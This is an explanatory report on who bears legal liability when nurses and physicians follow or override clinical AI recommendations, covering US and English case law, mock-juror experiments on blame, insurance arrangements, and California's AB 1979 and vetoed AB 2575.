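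A patient can also sue the hospital for its own negligence. Wisconsin's Supreme Court has held that a hospital must take reasonable care to find out whether a physician is competent before letting them practise there. A lawyer could argue that a hospital should vet an AI model in the same way, by looking into its past errors and repeating the check periodically, but judges may not accept that buying software is like appointing a physician.

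They could instead treat the model as a product that the hospital should have evaluated. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, the New Mexico Court of Appeals refused to hold a hospital strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for defective jaw implants that a physician had selected. It accepted that a negligence claim might be possible, but could not decide how much a hospital should investigate and doubted the value of expensive research that repeated the FDA's work.

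That doubt applies less to a sepsis model, because a hospital can run the model silently on its own patients and count the errors, whereas it cannot easily run its own trial of a jaw implant. Many hospitals already test their AI locally, so a hospital that had not would struggle to argue that testing was impractical.

Negligence claims can also arise from how software and devices are maintained. Mello and Guha describe *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which patients alleged that a hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. The court treated this as ordinary negligence rather than malpractice because the software handled administrative functions. That can help a patient, since many states impose extra procedural requirements on malpractice claims. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, human error in reprogramming an infusion pump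 led to a lethal dose of morphine, and the claim named physicians, a technician and the clinic.

### Claims against the developer

In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the Stanford brief's clearest case of software leading clinicians into error, the plaintiffs alleged that a badly designed screen in hospital ordering software made physicians believe they had scheduled an order when they had not. The court allowed the claim to proceed. The decision helps patients who can identify a specific fault in an interface, such as a confusing default. It does not settle whether a nurse should trust a risk score, because nobody in the case had to decide whether to accept a machine's clinical advice.

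Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, often without proof of carelessness. Courts have hesitated to apply it to medical software, partly because software is intangible and partly because a physician makes the final decision. Most states also expect the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed. Mello and Guha point out that the patient has to show how and why the program made a mistake, not just that it made one, which is very difficult with a model whose workings even experts struggle to explain.

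In one non-medical case that Mello and Guha cite, a court dismissed a design claim, reasoning that algorithms are not products. Courts may be growing less reluctant to treat them as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot continue so far as they concerned the app's design. That was an early ruling about a consumer app, so its weight in a hospital case is uncertain.

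FDA review protects few developers from these claims. Under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), federal law blocks most state claims about the safety of a device that went through full premarket approval, the agency's strictest review. Developers of nearly all medical AI have used an easier route, which mainly requires that the device be equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed patients to sue over a device cleared this way.

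### Bolam and Bolitho in England

English courts judge a clinician's conduct by two decisions, which Berz (2026) applies to medical AI in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was seriously injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint, precautions that doctors disagreed about at the time. The court held that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

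In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords limited the protection that expert opinion gives a doctor. A child had died after a doctor failed to put a breathing tube into his airway. The court held that the opinion must have a logical basis, which means the experts must have weighed the risks and benefits. It found that the opinion in that case met this requirement, and the claim failed.

A physician who overrides a sepsis flag would look for experts who would have done the same and can explain why. Under *Bolitho*, finding many colleagues who ignore every flag out of habit would not help her much.

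Berz asks whether a doctor is negligent for rejecting AI that is more accurate than the average doctor. She argues that accuracy alone is not enough, because software that beats the average may not beat this doctor with this patient. On her account, liability for rejecting an output can arise only under certain conditions:

- Using the tool was lawful and suited to the patient. It had regulatory approval, and the doctor was using it within its intended scope.
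- A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, had endorsed it. General acceptance within the profession could eventually take the place of endorsement.
- The doctor could understand, in clinical terms, why the tool had made that recommendation.

If all of these conditions hold, a doctor who rejects the output needs a reason related to the patient or to a known weakness of the tool. If any condition fails, she keeps her discretion, provided she uses it reasonably. Berz bases these proposed conditions on existing law, but no English court has adopted them.

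The third condition is the most debatable. An explanation may make it fairer to expect compliance, since it seems unfair to punish a doctor for doubting advice that nobody could explain to her. But it may not make compliance safer. In most of the experiments described earlier, explanations did little to help clinicians spot wrong advice and sometimes made that advice more convincing.

Doctors can also be liable for following AI. Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating because an endorsed tool wrongly reports that a patient has no brain tumour. Following the tool would normally be reasonable, but it might not be if the tool had not been validated for that type of patient, or if the doctor ignored symptoms that suggested a tumour. Where a mistake could be fatal and the tool gives no intelligible reason for its result, Berz thinks the doctor may have to check by conventional means.

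### What the records can prove

If a clinician departs from an established protocol, an English court will want an explanation and may infer negligence if there is none. Missing records can further weaken the defendant's case. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had not taken noise measurements it was obliged to take, so the court viewed the injured worker's evidence more favourably. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the court drew no adverse inference from a missing call log that nobody had a duty to keep.

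Berz expects judges to apply similar reasoning to AI. If a hospital deletes a model's outputs or cannot tell which version was running, the court might be more willing to believe the patient. NHS Resolution (2026), which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service (NHS) in England, advises hospitals to record which version was running and to document reasons for following AI recommendations as well as for overriding them.

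In practice, overriding an AI recommendation takes more work than following it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. To skip the biopsy, the specialist has to document the decision, justify it and reassure the patient. Accepting the flag risks putting the patient through an unnecessary procedure, but it leaves the specialist with less to explain.

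### The first English claims

In his September 2026 opinion article, Sokol reported that NHS Resolution had received its first claims identifying the use of AI in patient care as a possible factor. Sánchez relays this and cautions that the article was not peer-reviewed. His account gives neither the number of claims nor any detail of what happened, so the claims may not involve a clinician who followed or overrode AI advice. A claim is also only an allegation, and many never reach a judge.

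AI claims are certainly a tiny part of the total. Solicitors Journal's *NHS Resolution faces rising clinical claims* reports that there were 15,236 new clinical claims in 2025/26 and that NHS Resolution kept 84% of claims out of formal court proceedings. If AI claims follow the same pattern, most will end in settlements, from which other clinicians can learn little about the law.

Such claims may also be difficult to count. NHS Resolution's *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities* concerns a freedom of information request for the number of claims in which software or AI was a primary cause. NHS Resolution filed the request under the three older categories in that title, which may mean it has no separate code for AI.

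Professional regulators have also received a few cases. According to HSJ (2026), a health service trade journal, the General Medical Council received eight complaints in 2025 about doctors' alleged misuse of AI and six more in the first half of 2026. The regulator for nurses and midwives received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026. HSJ's figures do not separate misuse of clinical recommendations from other misuse, such as an inaccurate AI-written note.

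Inquests may produce public findings before the civil courts do. The law firm Weightmans predicts in *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026) that coroners will ask whether an AI output was "advisory or determinative" and how much human oversight the hospital expected. Those questions would reveal any difference between the written policy and what happened on the ward.

### How thin the case law is

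Mello and Guha reviewed 803 American court cases and selected 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software. Some of these cases arose outside healthcare, and many concerned ordinary software. Courts generally did not distinguish AI from other software, so a ruling about an infusion pump could influence a case about a sepsis model.

No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to have decided whether a clinician was negligent in following or overriding an AI recommendation. *Sampson* came close, but the decision Mello and Guha describe only let the case against the physicians go to trial. NHS Resolution says that English case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for AI. In the meantime, experiments with mock jurors, including the one reported in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, have used the scenarios of Price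 and colleagues as a starting point.

The general principles are more settled than this suggests. In July 2026 a group of legal experts, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, published a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that *Bolam* still applies and that NHS trusts using AI have a non-delegable duty of care. This duty means a trust cannot escape liability merely by showing it left the task to someone else.

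### Who pays, and what insurance covers

An NHS nurse is unlikely to pay damages herself. NHS Resolution expects patients to sue the NHS organisation far more often than the developer, and its schemes cover AI used to treat NHS patients in the course of employment. The cover applies even if staff used the AI in a way the hospital had not approved, so an override that broke a protocol should not leave the patient without compensation. The schemes do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence or protect anyone from dismissal.

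Doctors outside those schemes have more reason to worry. The Medical Protection Society (MPS), which indemnifies doctors, warned in June 2026 that under current UK product law patients might sue only the clinician. In one of its examples, an AI wrongly recommends more warfarin and the patient bleeds severely, and the MPS said the clinician could be "held wholly liable" (The Guardian, 2026). The MPS has an interest in shifting some of the cost to developers, but *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* (Pye, 2026) reports that medical defence organisations also tell their own members that a faulty tool is no defence. NHS England warns general practices that they "may still be liable" even for software that only transcribes consultations (Pulse, 2026).

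In the United States, insurance cover for claims involving AI depends on the policy. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. They apply to general business liability policies, not to malpractice cover, and a sepsis score is usually not generative AI. A hospital still has reason to check its policies, because a claim that it chose or maintained software badly might fall under a different policy from a claim that its nurse was careless.

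Hospitals can also shift liability costs by contract. Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for errors in a model's output, that hospitals should pay for poor deployment or misuse, and that contracts should require a minimum level of insurance. They thought in 2024 that hospitals had the bargaining power to get such terms because many developers were competing for their business. Digital Diagnostics, which sells an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance for the test and accepts liability for injuries it causes.

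NHS Resolution warns that an English hospital could take on additional liability if it instead agrees to carry the developer's risk. The nurse would probably never see that contract, but if it makes the hospital pay whenever staff fail to act on a flag, her managers have another reason to discourage overrides.

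## How do mock jurors judge following and overriding?

When an American malpractice claim goes to trial, a jury usually decides whether the clinician was negligent. There are almost no verdicts on clinicians who followed or overrode AI, so researchers have given ordinary adults hypothetical cases and asked how they would decide them.

### What a mock jury can show

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign each participant one version of a short case to read. The versions differ in one fact, such as whether the AI flagged a scan. If people who read one version blame the physician more often, the changed fact is probably the reason.

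The percentages are a poor guide to a real physician's chance of losing a lawsuit. Most participants in these experiments read a summary and answered questions alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from each side, receive the judge's instructions on the law and deliberate together. A judge can also end a case before trial if the evidence could reasonably support only one result.

Most claims settle, but jurors' opinions still matter. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, point out that both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

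### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

In March 2026, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published an experiment in Nature Health that tested how the order of reading affects mock jurors' judgments. In the case the jurors considered, a 50-year-old patient came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating physician wanted to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen bleeding, and first ordered a CT scan to rule out a brain bleed. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The drug worsened the bleeding and left the patient with irreversible brain damage.

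In one version, the radiologist knew about the flag and read the scan once. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 282 participants first learned that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists under the circumstances", then judged whether this radiologist had done so. After a single reading, 106 of 142 (75%; 95% confidence interval about 67% to 81%) said the radiologist had not, compared with 74 of 140 (53%; about 45% to 61%) after two readings. AJMC prints the upper limit for the single reading as 88.2%, which does not fit the counts. By a rough calculation, the 22-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 points.

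The researchers did not investigate the reasons for the gap, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Jurors may have thought two readings showed more care, or they may have valued an opinion the radiologist formed without help. A third version, in which the radiologist does both readings after the flag, would help separate these explanations.

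A hospital that sets the order of reading could have radiologists record their findings before they see the AI's result. The system should timestamp each finding, since a patient's lawyer may otherwise question whether the first reading took place. The record could also hurt a radiologist by showing that she first suspected a bleed, then changed her mind because the AI found nothing.

Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist misses something. The experiment did not test cases in which the AI also misses it. Because the experiment measured blame and the patient suffered the same injury in both versions, a hospital needs other evidence that the extra reading helps patients.

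This arrangement is harder to copy for sepsis, because a flag can appear at any moment. A nurse's routine note from an hour earlier might show that she had formed her own view, but nobody has tested whether jurors would give her credit for it.

### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

Bernstein and colleagues had used the same brain-bleed case in an earlier experiment, published in NEJM AI in 2025. It covered 1,334 US adults, of whom 652 judged the missed bleed and 682 a missed lung cancer. Cheng and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, give the single yes-or-no question as "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" The table shows the share who answered no, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

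| What participants read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a bleed clearly more harshly when an AI had found it than when the radiologist had no AI. When the AI had missed it too, this did not clearly protect the radiologist unless the jurors also learned the AI's error rate.

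In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and feel more sympathy for radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. That fits the false-alarm figure, since a flag that is wrong half the time is easier to dismiss. The 1% figure has another possible explanation. If an AI that misses so little missed the bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see. Bernstein's explanation implies that a higher miss rate would help the radiologist more, while this one implies that it would help less. The experiment used only one rate for each kind of error, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

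Error rates had less effect in the cancer case. With roughly 136 people in each group, differences of six or seven points could easily be due to chance. The researchers thought participants might have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes differently.

A hospital's measurements of its AI's errors on its own patients could become evidence at a trial. If most sepsis flags were false alarms, a nurse sued for dismissing one would want the jury to know. The patient's lawyer could answer that even a small chance of a deadly infection called for an examination.

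Grayson Baird, a co-author of both experiments, told Penn State that the risk of this kind of blame discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. He said patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of extra scans and tests.

### Standard and unusual advice

Tobia and colleagues tested treatment advice instead of a missed finding. In March 2020, a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults each read about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an AI system, which recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg). The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the chosen dose harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with higher scores meaning less blame.

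The table adds the scores of US adults in a 2023 repetition, reported in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

| AI recommends | Physician | Dose given | Score in 2020 | Score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Unusual dose | Accepts | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose | Rejects | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
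| Standard dose | Rejects | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Participants seem to have given separate credit for standard care and for following the AI. In 2020, giving the standard dose added 0.68 points whether or not the physician followed the AI (5.77 − 5.09, or 4.55 − 3.87), and following the AI added 1.22 points at either dose. Rejecting unusual advice brought no clear protection because a physician who did so gained 0.68 points for giving standard care but lost 1.22 for departing from the AI, ending 0.54 points below one who accepted it.

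Tobia and colleagues treat the two responses to unusual advice as roughly equivalent. They had decided in advance to count anything below a medium-sized effect as equivalent, and the 0.54-point gap, though statistically significant, fell below that threshold. In 2023 the gap was 0.13 and could have been due to chance. The order of the four scores stayed the same, but following the AI now raised the score by 0.42 points and standard care raised it by 0.29. The 2023 survey worded its question slightly differently, so the drop doesn't prove that Americans had become less impressed by AI.

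Participants judged a physician who gave an unusual dose on the AI's advice no more harshly than one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. In the legal analysis by Price and colleagues, however, following the AI does not excuse an unusual dose. In a real case, a judge might also dismiss the claim against the physician who gave the standard dose before any juror could fault her for ignoring the AI.

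Both experiments excluded many participants, mostly for failing comprehension or attention checks or not finishing. The first dropped about a third of those who completed it, and the second dropped nearly half of its American participants. Courts cannot remove inattentive jurors as easily, but Tobia and colleagues found similar results when they put the excluded participants back in.

The 2023 survey also included 1,358 German adults, and 248 German physicians took part in 2023 and 2024. German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so physicians' opinions matter more there than lay people's. The physicians were more lenient overall. They rated accepting standard advice and accepting unusual advice about equally, at around 6, and rated rejecting standard advice lowest, at 5.31. They all worked at academic hospitals and may have had less forensic experience than the experts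 courts usually appoint.

Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* uses the 2020 results to advise physicians to follow AI unless they feel strongly that it is wrong. This advice goes further than the experiment supports, because every patient in it was harmed, and a physician's risk of losing a lawsuit also depends on how likely her decision is to injure anyone. Suppose jurors would blame her for half the injuries caused by accepting a recommendation and three-quarters of those caused by rejecting it. If accepting it would injure 10 patients in 100 and rejecting it would injure 4, she would be blamed for five injuries per 100 patients if she followed the AI and three if she overrode it. Tobia and colleagues make the same point without numbers, saying that a high enough risk of harm should outweigh the legal incentive.

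### Earlier experiments with simpler aids

Hal Arkes and his colleagues ran the most realistic of these experiments, which is also one of the oldest. They sent a DVD of a staged malpractice trial to 1,000 adults eligible for jury service, and 655 returned usable answers. The physician in the trial had to decide whether to operate for suspected appendicitis. In some versions he used the Alvarado score, which adds up points for symptoms and test results, and either followed or overrode it. The patient had the same bad outcome in all eight versions.

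Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) report in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* that using the aid's score did not affect whether jurors found that the physician had met the standard of care. Jurors instead favoured physicians who operated when there were many symptoms and did not operate when there were few. But among the physicians they found liable, jurors more harshly punished those who had defied the score.

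*Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), an earlier conference report apparently on the same trial, is less reassuring. It reported that jurors were also more likely to find against a physician who ignored a high score, which pointed towards appendicitis. The 2008 abstract doesn't mention this result. The journal article is the better guide because it came later and went through fuller review, but the difference is a reason not to treat the verdicts as settled.

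Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, asked 320 medical students and undergraduates to judge cases in which a doctor's decision had turned out badly. Doctors who agreed with a computer aid, or followed it against their own opinion, received less blame. Doctors who defied it received about as much blame as those who had no aid. The medical students were more lenient, but they accurately predicted how undergraduates would answer.

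A physician who never looks at the aid may escape this comparison. *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid* (Pezzo, Nash and colleagues) found that failing to consult an available aid had no significant effect on how competent participants thought a physician was. This finding concerns competence rather than liability, but if jurors reacted the same way, a clinician could be safer leaving a score unopened than reading it and disagreeing. That would be a bad incentive under an advisory policy, and requiring clinicians to look at the output would remove it.

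### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People analysed | Overriding compared with following or agreeing | Overriding compared with having no aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature Health, 2026 (AJMC) | 282 | Not tested; all radiologists overrode the AI, and a first reading alone reduced blame | Not tested |
| NEJM AI, 2025 (AuntMinnie) | 1,334 | More blame | More blame |
| Tobia and colleagues | 1,356 | Much more blame if the advice was standard, slightly more if unusual | Not tested |
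| *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, US adults | 1,202 | More blame if the advice was standard, about the same if unusual | Not tested |
| Arkes and colleagues | 655 | Harsher punishment once found liable | Using an aid did not affect the verdict |
| Pezzo and Pezzo, second experiment | 320 | More blame | About the same blame |

In most of the experiments, participants judged clinicians more harshly for overriding the aid than for following it when a patient came to harm. The results conflict most clearly on whether overriding also looks worse than having no aid. Bernstein's participants thought it did, but Pezzo and Pezzo's did not.

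The type of error may explain some of this. People who read about a missed bleed never saw the scan, so the AI's flag was their best clue that a careful radiologist would have found it. Arkes's jurors learned the patient's symptoms and could judge for themselves whether surgery made sense. A sepsis case would fall between the two, since jurors could understand a fever or low blood pressure but not how the model had weighed them. Public expectations of computers may also have risen since 2006.

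Participants also answered different questions. Bernstein's participants judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and most found against the one who had missed what the AI found. Participants in the chemotherapy experiments rated whether a reasonable physician could have chosen the dose, which is easier to agree with, and the average score was above the midpoint in nearly every version.

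### The test that is missing

As described in their published accounts, none of these experiments told participants whether hospital policy required the clinician to follow the advice or only permitted it. The chemotherapy cases came closest by presenting the AI as a routine or default tool, but they did not specify whether the physician needed permission to reject its advice. They also concerned physicians, so they do not show how jurors would judge a nurse with less authority.

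The missing experiment could use the man with asthma. In half the versions the nurse follows a wrong flag and the fluid kills him, and in the other half she overrides a correct one and he dies of sepsis. Participants would read one of four policies:

- no mention of a policy
- the nurse may dismiss the flag freely
- she may dismiss it if she records a reason
- she must start the protocol unless a physician releases her

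This makes eight versions. The results are hard to predict, because a binding rule might make an override look like disobedience, or it might make the hospital look responsible for what happens when the clinician obeys.

Participants should therefore judge both the hospital and the nurse, and divide the fault between them. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a 2026 research protocol, cites evidence that institutions attract more blame after harm involving AI. The list of parties that participants can blame also affects how they divide the fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a third of 199 mock jurors assigned some fault to the AI. When they learned that it could not legally bear fault, they often moved the blame to the victim or to the AI's user, who in a hospital could be the nurse.

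Researchers would need about 170 people per version, or nearly 1,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two policies. Testing whether a policy changes the extra blame for overriding would take about twice as many people, because it compares two differences.

A second stage could add expert witnesses, a judge's instruction that the policy is evidence but does not settle the standard of care, and group discussion. The discussion could follow the method in *Diverging Decisions?*, where mock jurors in a civil case each gave their preferred verdict alone, then had 30 minutes to deliberate and agree. With juries of six, 170 verdicts on one version would take 1,020 people, so researchers would probably test only the two or three most important versions this way.

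Another version should say that the written policy makes the flag optional, but that managers circulate a monthly list of nurses who gave antibiotics late. If jurors judged this nurse as they judged the one under a binding rule, a hospital could not count on advisory wording to shift the blame to her.

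## Which laws protect the clinician's power to override?

Several American states have laws that keep clinical judgment with licensed staff when they use AI, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*. Much depends on the wording of these laws, and California's legislature rewrote the central duty in its new statute, AB 1979, several times before passing it. The statute concerns whether a nurse, for example, is free to disagree with a sepsis flag. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, but the same day he vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, that would have protected the nurse's job if she disagreed.

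### How the duty in AB 1979 changed

The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, and two state licensing boards analysed it as it moved through the legislature. The table draws on the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) for the first version of the bill, the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) for the second, and a later analysis by the same board for the third.

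| Version | What a hospital had to do |
|---|---|
| 9 April 2026 | Not use AI for any task that replaces a licensed professional's judgment |
| 23 April 2026 | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the AI's output, and that a professional exercises independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on it |
| 2 July 2026 | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgment whenever the output informs a patient's care |

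The July wording became law almost unchanged. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, Chapter 854 of the 2026 statutes, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

If a nurse accepted every sepsis flag without thinking, the hospital would have been at fault under the version of 23 April, because nobody had exercised any judgment. Under the enacted law it would probably not be at fault, because she could have used her judgment. The law therefore does little about automation bias. The change still has a practical justification, because a hospital cannot guarantee that a tired nurse will use her judgment, even if it leaves her free to do so.

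The phrase "reasonable steps" weakens the duty further. If a nurse lost her freedom to disagree because one manager ignored the policy, the hospital could still be in compliance, provided it had trained its managers properly and corrected the problem. The legislature also dropped the ban on decisions based solely on AI. Digests of successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that "retains the ability" appeared in the bill before that ban was removed.

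One amendment helped nurses by extending the duty to all care that the AI's output informs. The April version applied when a professional reviewed and approved a decision, which is mostly a physician's task. The law also defines "health care provider" broadly enough to include registered nurses.

Summaries of the law can make it sound stricter than it is. The law firm Holland & Knight's guide *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes a duty to ensure that a provider "exercises" independent judgment, which is closer to the April version. A hospital that relied on that description might collect proof that nurses had thought about each flag, although the statute concerns whether they were free to reject it.

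The duty covers only AI systems, so, like Nebraska's policy, it probably leaves out simple rule-based alarms.

### An override that needs approval

At level 5 on the six-level scale, the nurse must start the sepsis protocol unless a physician releases her from it. A hospital could defend this rule by noting that the statute protects "a licensed health care provider" and that the physician, who is one, keeps full discretion. The statute also protects providers only within their scope of practice, and ordering two litres of fluid is normally outside a nurse's scope.

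The nurse can reasonably reply that the statute protects a provider's judgment in "their care of a patient", and that she is caring for the man with asthma. Her scope of practice includes assessing him and questioning an unsafe order, though not prescribing. If she must give the fluid while she waits for the physician, she cannot act on her judgment in time.

A level 5 rule that lets the nurse hold the fluid until the physician answers would therefore probably comply, but one that makes her start it immediately is much harder to defend. Requiring an attending physician to get a department head's approval would also be doubtful, because choosing the treatment is within the physician's scope. No court has yet interpreted the law, so a hospital that doesn't want to be the test case should let the nurse wait.

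Level 4, where the hospital asks for a reason, is easier to reconcile with the statute because the clinician still decides. A separate prohibition applies to Level 6. Hospitals may not use AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, which seems to rule out software that prescribes antibiotics by itself. The statute does not define "independently," and a hospital could argue that the software isn't acting independently because its physicians approved the orders in advance.

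Another clause bars AI from directing or instructing unlicensed staff in clinical work that requires a licence. It does not cover registered nurses, who have to rely on the general duty about independent judgment.

It is harder to judge cases where clinicians are formally free to override a recommendation but feel compelled to follow it. For example, a hospital may allow nurses to dismiss the flag but circulate monthly lists of late antibiotics. If the hospital knows that its nurses are afraid to dismiss the flag and does nothing, a lawyer could plausibly argue that it has not taken reasonable steps, though this argument is untested.

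The law's main weakness is enforcement. Physicians who violate it fall under the jurisdiction of the state's medical boards, and licensing boards can seek an injunction when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. The law also preserves regulators' other powers. But it sets no fine for a hospital that takes away a nurse's discretion, and it gives the nurse no procedure for complaining. In their digests of some earlier versions, the legislature's lawyers noted that the duties on hospitals would expand the scope of a crime. In the final digest, they noted this only for the part on medical confidentiality.

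### The protection that California rejected

AB 2575 would have barred employers from retaliating against someone providing direct patient care "based solely on" that person's overriding or relying on a clinical AI system. The Labor Commissioner, who enforces state employment law, could have investigated a worker's complaint, ordered temporary relief and issued a citation. The Assembly agreed to the final text, available in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), by 51 votes to 16 on 31 August.

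Under the bill, a nurse still had to meet the standard of care, stay within her scope of practice and follow her employer's written policies, except any policy that required her to accept the AI's output, defer to it or refrain from overriding it. Without that exception, a hospital could have written "follow the sepsis flag" into a protocol and disciplined her for breaking the protocol.

A hospital might still have got round the exception. Its protocol could have required fluid for every patient with "suspected sepsis" without mentioning the software, while everyone on the ward took its flags to mean that sepsis was suspected. The Commissioner would have had to decide whether that amounted to deferring to the AI.

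The second half of AB 2575 concerned lawsuits by patients. California already bars defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill would also have barred companies that develop or modify clinical AI, and hospitals that select or deploy it, from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the AI was a superseding cause that ended their own liability. They could still have disputed causation in other ways and argued that the clinician shared the fault.

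Supporters presented protection from retaliation and protection from blame as a single safeguard. National Nurses United argued that workers should be free to override unsafe output without fear of retaliation, and that companies should not be able to scapegoat the person who used the tool. A supporting statement quoted by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) objected to holding workers liable for the errors of AI their employers forced them to use, whether or not they followed it. This fairness argument is strong because a nurse who can be disciplined for overriding the tool and sued for following it has no safe choice.

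The California Hospital Association complained in *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* that a hospital could take no adverse action against a worker who overrode the system "even when a patient is harmed". That overstates the final bill, because a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse whose override fell below the standard of care. But the hospital would have had to show that it was punishing poor care and not the override, and in many cases the override would have been the poor care. Hospital managers might reasonably have worried that they could not remove a dangerous clinician quickly.

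An analysis for the California State Assembly's privacy committee lists the California Medical Association, which represents physicians, among the opponents of an earlier version of the bill, so the bill did not simply divide staff from managers.

According to Holland & Knight's summary of his veto message, Newsom rejected the bill because he considered the "solely based on" test impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. But he praised the bill's aim and urged the legislature to return to it.

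The first criticism is convincing because employers rarely have only one reason for disciplining somebody. If a nurse rightly dismissed a flag but charted her assessment two hours late, the hospital could cite the late charting. The word "solely" was a compromise, which the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) recorded as an amendment in the spring. It reduced the burden on hospitals and made the protection easier to evade.

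The bill partly addressed the second criticism by providing that the Commissioner did not have to rule on whether the worker had met the standard of care. But if a hospital said it had dismissed a nurse for poor care, the Commissioner would have to decide whether that was the real reason, which would be difficult without forming some view of the care.

A new bill could borrow California's test for whistleblower cases. An employee there must show that her report contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. An independent panel of nurses and physicians could advise the Commissioner on the clinical facts.

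### What protects a Californian nurse after the veto

The physician Azra Bihorac argues in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that the state kept clinicians' judgment in the law but left out the protections for disagreeing with an algorithm. That is true of the two bills, but older laws give nurses some protection.

Section 1278.5 of California's Health and Safety Code prohibits a health facility from retaliating against staff who complain to it about the quality of care. If the facility knows about the complaint and punishes the employee within 120 days, courts presume retaliation unless the facility rebuts it. The law protects the complaint rather than the override, so a nurse who closes a flag without complaining gets little protection. A nurse who also reports that the flag is endangering patients with heart failure is much better protected.

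She might also sue if she loses her job. California courts allow claims over dismissals that violate a fundamental public policy, and she could argue that AB 1979 establishes one. AB 2575 would have strengthened that argument by declaring it state policy that clinicians are free to use their judgment.

Two other bills that Newsom signed protect overrides less directly. SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, prevents employers from disciplining or dismissing a worker based on software output alone. A person must corroborate the output with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. This would help a nurse whose employer used software to score her performance. But a sepsis flag is a prediction about a patient, so a manager who counted her dismissed flags by hand could argue that SB 947 didn't apply.

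SB 503, in force from January 2027, addresses bias in clinical AI. Holland & Knight explain that developers must document a system's intended uses, foreseeable risks, training data and performance for the hospitals that use it. Hospitals must monitor the system's effects and make reasonable efforts to reduce bias. ATA Action (2026), a telehealth lobby group, also asked Newsom to veto this bill. The law gives no one a right to override, but a nurse could more easily justify an override if her hospital gave her evidence that the model performs badly for patients like hers.

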